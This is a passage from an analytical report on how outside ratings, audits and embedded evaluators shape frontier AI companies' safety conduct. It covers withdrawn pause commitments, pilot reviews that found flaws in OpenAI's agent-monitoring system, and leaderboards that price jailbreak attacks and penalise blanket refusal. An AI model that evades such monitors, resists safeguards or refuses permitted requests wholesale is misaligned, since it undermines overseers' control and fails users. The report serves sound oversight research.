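The table covers the main requests that the two 2025 editions made and that readers can check against the Summer 2026 edition. It includes requests that companies ignored, because successes are easy to find if one looks only for changes that match a request.

| Request | Date | Asked of | Result by June 2026 |
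|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the full whistleblowing policy | July 2025 | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | Anthropic published it |
| Improve the draft framework | July 2025 | xAI | Final version in August 2025, with no better grade |
| Publish a first plan for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | July 2025 | All seven companies | Reviewers found no credible plan |
| Publish a safety framework | December 2025 | Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None did |
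| Answer the survey | December 2025 | Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Meta answered |
| Sign the EU Code of Practice | December 2025 | Meta, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | None signed |
| Make thresholds measurable | December 2025 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind | The institute repeated the request to all three |

Companies did not act on most of this advice, including some that would have required little effort. Where they did act, they published a document or answered questions. None of the three leaders replaced its loosely worded thresholds with measurable ones, although measurable thresholds would have made it much easier for outsiders to tell when a company had to act. Six months is a short time to make that change because the science behind numerical thresholds is still weak. But the Future of Life Institute notes that the same weakness has persisted since earlier editions.

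### The retreat from pause commitments

Companies disclosed more in some areas, but the four with the best grades (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) have all weakened or voided commitments to pause unilaterally if a model became too dangerous, according to the Summer 2026 edition. Yet their grades for safety frameworks did not all fall.

| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 | What reviewers found about pausing |
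|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | B- | Now only considers a pause, depending on competitors |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | May adjust requirements in response to competitors |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C+ | C | Has in effect voided its earlier commitments |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | Has retreated from its commitments |

Two of the four received a higher grade in July 2026 than in December 2025, one stayed level, and only Google DeepMind went down.

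OpenAI's case shows that a rater can react late. The company published version 2 of its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025 and has not replaced it since. The framework lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if a rival has released a dangerous model without similar protection. OpenAI must first establish that the overall risk of severe harm would not increase, acknowledge the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. The institute was still collecting evidence for its Summer 2025 edition when the framework appeared, and that edition praised OpenAI for a more robust approach to risk management. A year later, reviewers cited the competitor clause in the same document as a step backwards. They may have become more concerned after other companies adopted similar clauses.

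Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all published new versions of their safety frameworks between February and April 2026. Competition is the obvious explanation, since the reviewers found that under frameworks across the industry, a developer need not apply its rules strictly if its competitors do not. SB 53 may have added to the pressure by making a written promise to pause enforceable. The law could not explain OpenAI's change, which came five months before the governor signed it.

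### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's retreat drew the most criticism because the company had been the first to make the promise. Its original policy, from September 2023, committed it to pause training or delay deployment whenever its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. Later versions set required safeguards for each capability threshold. If Anthropic could not put them in place, it had to reduce the risk by other means and, as a last resort, stop training more capable models.

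Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy also separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the recommendations are stricter. They call on developers to argue convincingly that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing their models. Anthropic's own commitments on biological and chemical weapons are mainly to keep or extend its existing protections.

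Anthropic may now also justify a release partly by comparing its model with its competitors' models. Suppose a new model would increase the risk of a biological attack, but a rival already sells one that is equally capable and less well protected. Anthropic could argue that its own release adds little to the danger. If this argument plays a major part in a decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board, must approve it.

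The company's reason was that a pause by one careful developer might make the world less safe, because developers with weaker protections would then determine the pace of development. The argument has some force. METR's original 2023 proposal contained a similar exception, though with stricter conditions, and a company that stops alone loses the revenue and the models it uses for safety research.

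But every developer can reason the same way. If two companies are level and each will pause only when it has a clear lead, neither will pause, however dangerous their models become. This is the "collective race to the bottom" that the reviewers feared. In June 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, but only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time under terms everyone could verify. Neither defined what would trigger such a pause or who would judge whether the others had kept to it.

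The new policy also added several things that raters had wanted. Anthropic now promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. About once a year, it will commission a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether those procedures kept anyone safe. Raters had repeatedly complained that no outsider checked how developers applied their frameworks.

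The Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to Anthropic in July 2026 was to reverse the change on pausing. One reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its framework rose from C+ to B-, the highest of the nine companies, and its overall score fell by only 0.01. The reviewers credited the policy's detailed definitions, its threat models, the officer responsible for carrying it out and the new outside reviews. The grade might have been higher without the retreat, but the published averages do not show by how much.

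Anthropic was unlikely to lose first place because of its framework score. It led OpenAI by 0.38 points overall, and the framework domain counts for a sixth of the total. Its score in that domain alone would have had to fall by about 2.3 points, from a B- to roughly an F or a D-, for it to lose the lead. Reviewers would be unlikely to give that grade to one of the most detailed frameworks in the industry. When an index averages six domains, withdrawing one promise therefore has little effect on a company's overall score, even if the reviewers consider that promise the most important one. The institute could give the pause commitment its own indicator and report each year whether it had become stronger or weaker, so that a withdrawal would be visible even if the company had improved in other areas.

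### What a series without a comparison group can show

Measuring the effect of grading would require similar companies that nobody graded. None exist, because the raters have graded nearly every leading developer. The companies they leave out are smaller or less capable, and would probably behave differently from the leading developers even if nobody were graded.

The series can still rule out some explanations. The July 2025 advice did not produce Meta's version 1.1, which came out before it. Grades were also not enough to preserve the pause commitments, since the four companies with the best grades all weakened theirs while the institute was grading them. The record cannot show whether they would have weakened them sooner or further without that scrutiny.

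To get stronger evidence of its influence, a rater such as SaferAI could publish a random half of its suggested improvements now and the rest a year later, then compare how many suggestions from each half companies adopted during that year. Companies might read the suggestions made to their rivals, which would make the effect harder to measure, and a rater might not want to withhold advice that could prevent harm. But the comparison would separate the effect of the advice from the effects of new laws and scandals far better than another round of grades would.

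The companies' actions so far mostly fit the prediction that grading leads companies to disclose information before it leads them to accept burdensome commitments. Anthropic published a whistleblowing policy, and Meta answered a survey and named the people responsible for its decisions, but both weakened their promises to pause. If any of the four leading companies had kept its pause commitment intact, that would have counted against the prediction, but none did.

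Effort does not fully explain which changes companies make, though. A whistleblowing policy is easy to publish, yet three of the four companies that the institute asked still have not done so. They may fear that critics or lawyers would use the text against them, or they may care very little about a slightly better grade. The fall in Stanford's transparency scores also suggests that disclosure can be hard to sustain. And raters can observe a new document much more easily than a change in how a company trains its models, so they would see more disclosures than difficult changes even if companies made both equally often.

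## What studies of ratings in other industries found

Unlike researchers studying AI developers, those studying ratings in other industries have had comparison groups, usually because a rater expanded its coverage in stages or a government graded some places before others. Their studies suggest that ratings sometimes change conduct as well as paperwork. But the effects depend heavily on the setting, and a well-known result about restaurants did not hold up when it was re-examined.

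### Polluters rated for investors

KLD Research & Analytics rated companies' social and environmental records for investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible firms. In 2001 it extended its ratings to the thousand largest companies in a broad index of American shares, and in 2003 to the other two thousand. KLD chose these companies by size and none had applied, so they were not simply the ones that already planned to clean up. Researchers could measure the results with the US Toxics Release Inventory, to which plants in certain industries must report how many pounds of listed chemicals they release each year. The Environmental Protection Agency can fine plants that misreport.

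Chatterji and Toffel (2010), in *How firms respond to being rated*, used this expansion to study several hundred companies. Newly rated firms with a poor environmental rating then cut their emissions more than unrated firms and firms with better ratings did. *Shamed and Able*, an earlier version of the paper, predicted the largest improvements from firms that were shamed by a poor rating and could improve cheaply. Cheap improvements were often available. For example, one electronics company cut its lead emissions by replacing a plating bath every 24 months instead of every 18.

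The main weakness of comparing poorly rated firms with the rest is that KLD chose companies by size but did not assign poor ratings at random. A firm may receive a poor rating after an unusually dirty year and then emit less the next year regardless of the rating.

Sharkey and Bromley (2015), in *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?*, asked whether companies respond to KLD's ratings of their competitors as well as to their own. They followed 252 firms from 2000 to 2004 and examined how each firm's emissions changed as more of its peers were rated. In their data too, rated firms cut emissions more than unrated ones. But firms with poor ratings did not cut them more than other rated firms, so the study does not confirm that a bad grade prompts the improvement.

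Firms' emissions were about 6.6% lower for each additional percentage point in the share of their peers that had ratings. Among firms that had ratings themselves, emissions were about 15% lower per point for those with poor ratings and 9% lower for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Among unrated firms, emissions were about 1% lower per point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

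The direction of this result is more credible than its size. Taken literally, the figures mean that rating another 10% of a firm's peers would halve its emissions, which is too large an effect to believe. The way emissions were measured probably explains much of this. Sharkey and Bromley analysed the logarithm of emissions, after adding one pound so that they could include firms reporting zero. On that scale, a firm that goes from 1,000 pounds to nothing improves about as much as one that goes from a million pounds to 1,000. A few small polluters that stopped reporting any releases could therefore have had a large effect on the average.

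Firms with poor ratings responded to their peers' ratings only in competitive or heavily regulated industries. Unrated firms did so only in heavily regulated ones, such as mining, chemicals and oil refining. Sharkey and Bromley conclude that ratings complement regulation and competition but cannot be relied on to replace them. However, they could not assign ratings or peers at random, so other differences between these industries might explain part of the pattern.

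They also checked whether companies had reported less pollution without actually polluting less. Companies based in states with frequent inspections, where lying is riskier, reported reductions at least as large as those reported by companies elsewhere. This suggests the reductions were real, but it is not conclusive, because the inspection figures came from 2009 and a company's plants may be in a different state from its headquarters.

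Good ratings are less reliable than bad ones. Chatterji, Levine and Toffel found that KLD's "concerns" summarised a company's past pollution fairly well and slightly helped to predict its later pollution. KLD's "strengths" did not accurately predict pollution or violations of environmental rules. A good rating may even make a company perform worse. *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?*, a 2022 post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, describes a study of KLD's first ratings, in the early 1990s, which found that companies with favourable ratings performed worse afterwards. A company with a good rating may feel that it has done enough, or its shareholders may ask why it is spending more than it needs to.

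### Grades from governments

In 1995 Indonesia's environment agency began grading factories by colour under a programme called PROPER. Gold and green meant a plant did better than the law required, blue that it complied, red that it fell short, and black that it had made no serious effort. Neighbours and journalists who could not have interpreted a table of chemical measurements could easily understand the colours. About two-thirds of the 187 plants in the first round were red or black. The agency told most of them their grades privately and gave them six months to improve before it published the results, so some of the pressure came before any publicity.

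In *Public Disclosure of Industrial Pollution* (2007), García, Sterner and Afsah compared plants in PROPER with plants outside it and estimated that the programme reduced two standard measures of organic water pollution by about 32%. Plants with poor compliance records responded most, and the improvement began almost immediately. The study's main weakness is that the agency concentrated on large polluters instead of choosing plants at random. Those plants may have had more room to improve and more reason to fear enforcement.

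The Indonesian state wrote PROPER's standard, collected the data and issued the grades. PROPER is sometimes cited as a substitute for enforcement, because Indonesia's courts and inspectors rarely punished polluters at the time. Even so, a factory owner with a black grade, unlike an AI developer with an F from a nonprofit, had to consider what the agency that issued the grade might do next.

In January 1998, after a television exposé of dirty kitchens, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants hygiene grade cards, marked A, B or C, to display at the entrance. Cities within the county made display compulsory at different times, and Jin and Leslie (2003) used those differences to study the cards' effects in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*. Inspection scores rose by about 5% where display was compulsory. Restaurants with an A gained nearly 6% in revenue, while those with a B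 or C gained almost nothing or lost a little.

Higher scores could have meant cleaner kitchens or more lenient inspectors, so Jin and Leslie counted hospital admissions for illnesses that often come from food. Admissions fell by about 20% compared with the rest of California. For years this was one of the best pieces of evidence that a simple public grade can protect people from harm.

*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) re-examined the result using more years of hospital data and separate records of reported illnesses. It found that the largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had struck the south of the state before grading began. As the outbreak faded, illness fell in Los Angeles and also in neighbouring counties that had not changed how they graded restaurants. Once the analysis accounted for the outbreak,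 the effect of grading on health disappeared. The remaining evidence, that restaurants earned better scores and that diners noticed, is much weaker than evidence that fewer people fell ill.

Grades can also influence states. The US State Department's annual report on human trafficking sorts countries into tiers by their efforts against it. In *Politics by Number*, Kelley and Simmons (2015) compared countries in the report with countries it did not yet cover. Countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime once the report included them, and more likely still if they were on its watch list. The early reports covered only countries with a significant number of known victims, so the countries they left out were not an ideal comparison. A government can also pass a law without prosecuting anybody. Kelley and Simmons emphasise reputation, but the United States can also withhold some kinds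 of aid from countries in the lowest tier, a threat that no AI rater can make.

### The facial-analysis audits

The closest precedent in AI involves an earlier generation of products. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three companies' commercial software for guessing whether a face was a man's or a woman's, and named the companies. The test used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The software made by far the most mistakes on women with darker skin.

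Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* and added two companies that the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
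| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit and now did better than the two unnamed ones. The audit probably contributed, given the timing and size of the improvement.

The first audit did not test Amazon or Kairos, which weakens the comparison. Amazon could have started at 49% and improved by as many points as IBM. The sample is also only five companies. Both audits used the same photographs, so a company might have tuned its software to people like those in the test without improving it as much for everyone else.

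Amazon disputed the results that Raji and Buolamwini published in January 2019, saying they had tested an outdated version of its product and that guessing a person's gender is a different task from identifying that person. In June 2020 IBM withdrew from general-purpose facial recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police forces until a national law governed it. The audits had given campaigners evidence, but the companies made these decisions during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, which better explain the timing.

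The companies had good reason to fix the errors, since a more accurate product is easier to sell and collecting more varied photographs costs little compared with the revenue at stake. The restrictions they later placed on sales meant giving up revenue, and they accepted these only under much stronger public pressure. This fits the theory that grades first lead companies to make inexpensive improvements.

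### What companies and campaigners said about a ranking

Interviews can show how people inside companies use a ranking, but not what would have happened without it. Wang and colleagues cite Kogen's *From Statistics to Stories* (2024) as evidence that scoring companies can be useful. Kogen studied Ranking Digital Rights, an organisation that scores technology and telecommunications companies on their published policies for privacy and freedom of expression. She first carried out the research in 2018 as an evaluation required by the US State Department, one of the ranking's funders.

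Of the 22 companies in the ranking at the time, 15 had discussed their preliminary results with the organisation. Eleven agreed to an interview, as did one company outside the ranking. Eight of the twelve interviewees said their companies had changed their disclosures to match the ranking's recommendations. Companies that cared about their scores were probably more willing to talk, so the share among all 22 may be lower. Kogen says the evidence suggests at least a limited effect on disclosure.

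Ranking Digital Rights' *Our Impact* gives examples that outsiders can check. The telecommunications company MTN named the organisation as a source of standards for its first transparency report, and Telefónica carried out all three of the recommendations in its 2019 report card. But Ranking Digital Rights (2025) reported that the largest technology companies were stagnating on their human rights commitments and that some had retreated from transparency altogether. Scores on Stanford's transparency index for AI developers also fell after an early rise.

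Kogen also interviewed 14 civil society groups. They wanted reliable figures because companies and politicians dismiss individual complaints too easily. One group said the data "serve as very strong backup for the anecdotal stuff we collect". Five groups already used the data in this way or expected to.

But seven groups knew the ranking, considered it relevant to their work and had hardly used it. Each edition contained more than 10,000 data points, and small organisations did not know where to begin. They asked the ranking's staff to pick the "juiciest" findings and write the stories for them. Ranking Digital Rights' *Using Data to Support Social Movements*, Kogen's summary for a wider audience, argues that the staff could never write all these stories and should instead train campaigners to find the figures they need. Wang and colleagues' claim that the ranking "empowered social movements"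 goes further than these interviews support.

AI raters face the same problem. SaferAI publishes 780 scores with reasons for each, which is a lot for a campaigner to read. The Future of Life Institute's letter grades fit in a headline but explain little. A rater that wants campaigners to use its work probably needs to publish both a simple grade and the details, and help people get from one to the other.

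### When raters disagree

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings from six agencies. Correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, while credit ratings from the main agencies correlate at about 0.99. Credit raters all try to predict whether a borrower will default, and they can later see whether it did. ESG raters have no single event to predict, and neither do raters of AI safety frameworks.

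Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon divided the disagreement into three parts:

- **Measurement (56%):** raters assess the same quality in different ways. One may judge how a company treats its workers by how many leave, and another by how many take it to court.
- **Scope (38%):** raters include different qualities. One may count lobbying, for example, while another ignores it.
- **Weight (6%):** raters give the same qualities different importance.

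They also found that agencies that gave a company a high mark in one category tended to give it high marks in others, as though their general opinion of the company had affected their judgement of the details. The same could happen in the AI Safety Index, where one reviewer may grade a company in several domains.

When raters disagree, a company has less incentive to improve because it cannot tell which actions will earn it credit. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety measure costs $4 million and that a better grade from every rater would be worth $6 million. The company would adopt the measure. If half of its audience follows a rater that ignores the measure, the gain falls to $3 million and the company would not adopt it. The company can also quote whichever rater grades it highest. But a company that games one rater's formula gains less if its audience also consults raters with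 different formulas.

AI raters currently agree with each other more than ESG agencies do. The correlation between overall scores in SaferAI's 2026 study and the latest AI Safety Index is about 0.87, but only five companies appear in both, which is a very small sample. Some of the agreement also arises because the Index's reviewers work partly from SaferAI's indicators. Raters could send companies a clearer signal without copying each other's judgements if they measured a few practices the same way, such as whether a threshold specifies a test and a passing score, and continued to differ on what matters most.

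### Do the conditions hold for frontier AI?

The cases in which ratings seem to have worked have several features in common, though no study tested all of them together.

| Case | What outsiders could measure | Who could respond to a bad grade | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| American polluters | Pounds of toxic chemicals | Investors, customers | Required emissions reports; regulated the industries |
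| Indonesian factories | Water pollution, though mostly through the agency | Neighbours, journalists, the agency | Issued the grades |
| Los Angeles restaurants | Inspection scores | Diners | Inspected kitchens; could close them |
| Countries and trafficking | Whether a law exists | Other governments | The United States issued the grades and could withhold aid |
| Facial-analysis software | Error rates on photographs | Business customers, campaigners | Little |

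**An outcome that outsiders can measure.** Frontier AI mostly fails this condition. In the restaurant study, scores and revenue both moved in the hoped-for direction, and researchers needed records of illness to find out that grading had no detectable effect on health. If grades for AI frameworks rose, nobody could make the equivalent check, because there is no record of catastrophes to compare them with.

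Outsiders can measure some narrower properties of a model. Anyone with access to a released model can test how easily its safeguards break, just as Raji and Buolamwini tested facial analysis software without asking the companies. FAR.AI's leaderboard of model safeguards therefore meets this condition better than a grade for a framework does. Outsiders cannot find out this way how well a company protects its model weights or what its staff do with an unreleased model.

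The condition that **customers can switch** holds in part. A business that reaches a model over the internet can often replace it with a rival's after some software changes and testing. But customers also have to want to switch, and unlike diners, they would mostly be protecting other people. Sharkey and Bromley measured competition by how widely sales were spread among the companies in an industry, and only a few companies make the most capable AI models. Their results for competitive industries may therefore not apply to frontier developers, even if customers can switch easily.

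Outside bodies began grading AI companies when no regulator oversaw them, but large developers now have legal duties in California and the EU. If AI companies behave like the polluters, grades should have more influence now than they had in 2024 or 2025. With these laws in place, grades may also influence companies that nobody grades, since unrated polluters cut their emissions only in heavily regulated industries. The facial-analysis companies improved with little threat of regulation, so a regulator is not always necessary, at least when the improvement also makes the product better.

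The electronics company with its plating bath, the facial-analysis companies and probably many restaurants could improve their results at modest cost. A frontier developer can likewise improve its grade by publishing a whistleblowing policy, but agreeing to halt a profitable model would cost it much more. These studies give little reason to expect a private grade to persuade a company to make that large a sacrifice.

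Chatterji and Toffel found that the worst performers improved most among polluters, and García and colleagues found the same in Indonesia, but the AI Safety Index does not show this pattern either. Seven companies appeared in both the July 2025 and July 2026 editions. The three with the highest scores gained 0.15 points on average, while the other four gained 0.01. Among those four, xAI's score fell sharply and the scores of Meta, Z.ai and DeepSeek rose modestly. Seven companies are too few to settle whether the pattern holds for AI developers. But these companies had less reason to worry about a poor grade than an Indonesian factory did, since the factory's rater was also its regulator.

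## Tests and audits: does conduct match the graded documents?

A framework grade would be more useful if companies with better grades also handled their models more carefully. To find out whether they do, researchers need evidence from outside the framework. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, without more specific commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether a company's practices are adequate.

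### What companies published about their White House promises

Wang and colleagues took the wording of their thirty indicators from the eight promises companies had made to the White House, so they added no demands of their own. For example, they split the promise to research societal risks into four questions: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. They then searched company documents, with some help from an AI search tool, and gave a point wherever they found enough evidence.

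OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, with an average of 53%. Companies did worst on the three indicators for protecting model weights, which covered cybersecurity for the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can access the weights. The sixteen companies together earned 8 of the 48 available points on these indicators, and Meta earned none.

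SaferAI has scored the frameworks of eight of these companies. In both studies, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon scored higher than Nvidia and Cohere, although Microsoft and Amazon lead Nvidia by only two points in SaferAI's ratings. This is some evidence that companies with better frameworks also keep more of their other promises. But both scores depend on what a company publishes, so a company with a large policy staff can raise both by writing a detailed framework and documenting its other promises thoroughly, regardless of what its engineers do.

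Wang and colleagues left out leaks, press reports and outside analyses, so a company that describes a safeguard gets the same credit whether or not the safeguard works. Only one of the eight promises, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and the White House created no way to monitor any of them. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies could report on each promise six months after making it, but somebody else would still have to check the reports.

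### Compliance reviews

In a compliance review, an outside body checks whether a developer follows its own safety framework. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews when Homewood and colleagues wrote a guide to these reviews in 2025. The guide describes three versions a company could adopt.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | A Big Four accounting firm | A Big Four firm and an evaluator such as METR | A Big Four firm and experts on the subject |
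| Evidence | Documents on how the company means to govern itself | Also internal reports and staff interviews | Also evidence of daily practice, and technical systems |
| What the public learns | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report |
| If the company has not complied | No delay to its plans | It delays some actions until it complies in a few key areas | It delays some actions until it complies in key areas |
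| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

Under the minimalist version, a company that failed its review could make the same public announcement as one that passed. The reviewer would also see little more than a rater does. An organisation chart can show that a safety committee exists, but the reviewer would need internal reports to learn whether it met before a release. Interviews might reveal that managers had already promised customers a launch date. Only access to the monitoring system could show whether anyone had switched it on.

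Reviewers also have to turn the framework's language into something they can check. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating it into a list of controls. For instance, if a framework promises tests before release, the control could be a test report dated before the release. OpenAI's promise of appropriate security controls is harder to translate because the reviewer first has to decide what is appropriate, and so sets part of the standard.

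Companies have conflicting incentives when they write a framework. Precise commitments earn a better grade from SaferAI, but vague ones are easier to comply with and make a breach harder to prove. If raters and reviewers both published their results, the company with the worse framework could have the better compliance record.

Homewood and colleagues expect reviews to improve conduct as well as measure it. They cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, and note that staff may tell a reviewer about problems they have not reported to senior managers. The main danger is that reviewers see information that thieves would want. One study counted 247 third-party security incidents at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, an insider at Amazon Web Services noticed a misconfiguration during a security review and later used it to reach banking data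 at Capital One. Companies can reduce this risk by logging which files reviewers open and keeping the most sensitive ones in a supervised room. Some costs of a review are fixed regardless of its scope, so small developers may find reviews too expensive.

### AVERI's four levels of assurance

A compliance review can only compare a company with its own promises. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a paper led by AVERI's director, proposes audits that would also judge a company's practices against outside standards. It defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much an auditor had to take on trust.

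| Level | What the auditor does | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time and relies heavily on information from the company | The best existing practice; recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and considers risks across the company | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
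| AAL-3 | Takes fewer assumptions for granted and examines more of the company's systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously and can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a company claims that it monitors every AI agent it runs internally. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the monitor on agents the company provides. At AAL-2, the auditor could also compare the claim with internal records and question staff. Either auditor could miss a group of agents that the company had left out of its records. To rule out such an omission at AAL-4, an auditor would probably need an independent way to account for what the company's computers were doing.

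Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire, because companies constantly change their models and the software around them, and an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Each finding would state its assumptions and lapse automatically when they no longer hold, whereas letter grades in yearly or half-yearly indexes have no such expiry date.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that could carry out these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. They know what an audit requires, but they would also benefit if more companies commissioned one.

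### The reviews so far

METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, ran a pilot review at OpenAI from 21 July to 11 August 2026. According to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, each sent one researcher, who had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers worked under escort on devices that never left OpenAI's premises.

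Outside evaluators found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, but they did not verify the fixes. No rater could have found these weaknesses by reading OpenAI's safety framework.

OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could remove sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not disclose where it had done so. They said they expected more openness in future reviews.

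Anthropic has used outside reviewers mainly to check its Risk Reports, in which it assesses the dangers of its models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) mentions several such reviews by METR over the previous year. SecureBio has published a pilot review of one report and is examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the next. These reviews help readers judge whether Anthropic's account of its risks is sound. The yearly check of procedures that Anthropic promised in February would instead assess whether staff followed the company's own policy.

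### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Both companies also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which developers agreed to outside assessment.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving a METR team this access. OpenAI followed on 16 November with pilots involving four organisations. Of the four, Apollo Research has described its pilot in the most detail. The terms below come from Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026).

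| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Roughly the same internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Models, periods and questions agreed with OpenAI |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Information it withholds for security, intellectual property or technical reasons |
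| Publication | Anthropic has no veto, but can require narrow redactions | Apollo can publish its own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the supporting evidence |
| Openness about limits | METR can publicly dispute redactions | Apollo can explain the conditions and limits of its work |

Anthropic has therefore started to carry out its pledge, at least with METR. Its other partners have less access. SecureBio, for example, does narrowly defined work and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. METR's arrangement is probably closer to AAL-2 than earlier reviews were, because METR depends less on what the company chooses to tell it.

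OpenAI has only partly kept its promise. Apollo may speak to staff OpenAI has authorised, and must go through the company to follow up on confidential information. OpenAI did agree not to withhold data merely because it was unfavourable, although outsiders may struggle to tell an unfavourable document from a commercially sensitive one. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). He praised the choice of partners, but noted that OpenAI had presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord without mentioning Altman's stronger pledge.

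The other three pilots differ in how much they could reveal about OpenAI's conduct:

- METR will look for dangerous behaviour that OpenAI's internal tests may have missed, and can decide for itself what to investigate. OpenAI and METR were still discussing the scope of a second assessment, on whether OpenAI's own systems can recognise such behaviour.
- Transluce will examine whether OpenAI runs adequate safety tests after training. In 2027 it plans to study how the company uses the results to decide whether a model is ready for release.
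- Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will analyse models during training. It mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, so its work is closer to technical assistance than to an audit.

Transluce's second study is the most relevant to framework grades. Raters give credit for rules that require stronger safeguards or a delay after a bad test result, but they cannot see what managers do when they receive one.

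Both companies choose their own evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement so that developers cannot shop around for favourable auditors. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI initially sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. METR can question a redaction in public, but it needs the company's cooperation to continue its work, so this right will be most useful if METR can object without losing access.

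### Rankings based on tests of models

In July 2026 FAR.AI ran the same attacks against four models and estimated what it would cost an attacker to make each one help reliably with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol withstood every attack, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and xAI's Grok 4.5 did not. The estimated costs differed by more than a factor of 100.

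This order matches the one in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, but the gaps between companies differ. Google DeepMind's framework grade was only one step below OpenAI's, yet its model's safeguards were much closer in strength to xAI's than to OpenAI's. A buyer who relied on the framework grades would have greatly underestimated the difference between the safeguards on Google's and OpenAI's models.

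FAR.AI also proposed a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a list of attacks that every frontier model should withstand. It built the standard entirely from defences that some developers already use, so a model that fails has a weakness that its developer's rivals have already dealt with. A model that meets the standard may still be unsafe, because FAR.AI tests only a selection of attacks. Governments could use such a standard when they buy AI systems, without having to judge the company's framework.

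Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a broader Safety Index on 1 December. The index combines five evaluations and scores models for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones on similar subjects. If only refusals counted, a model that refused everything would come first. With invented weights of 60% for refusals and 40% for helpful answers, that model would score 60, while one that handled 90% of both kinds of request correctly would score 90.

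The Safety Index starts with harms that almost everyone condemns and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias. Artificial Analysis chose the harms with help from industry partners, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Naver, which also develop models. The index is therefore less independent of the industry than a rating by an outside body working alone. Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, but runs open models without additional safety filters, as anyone who downloads them could.

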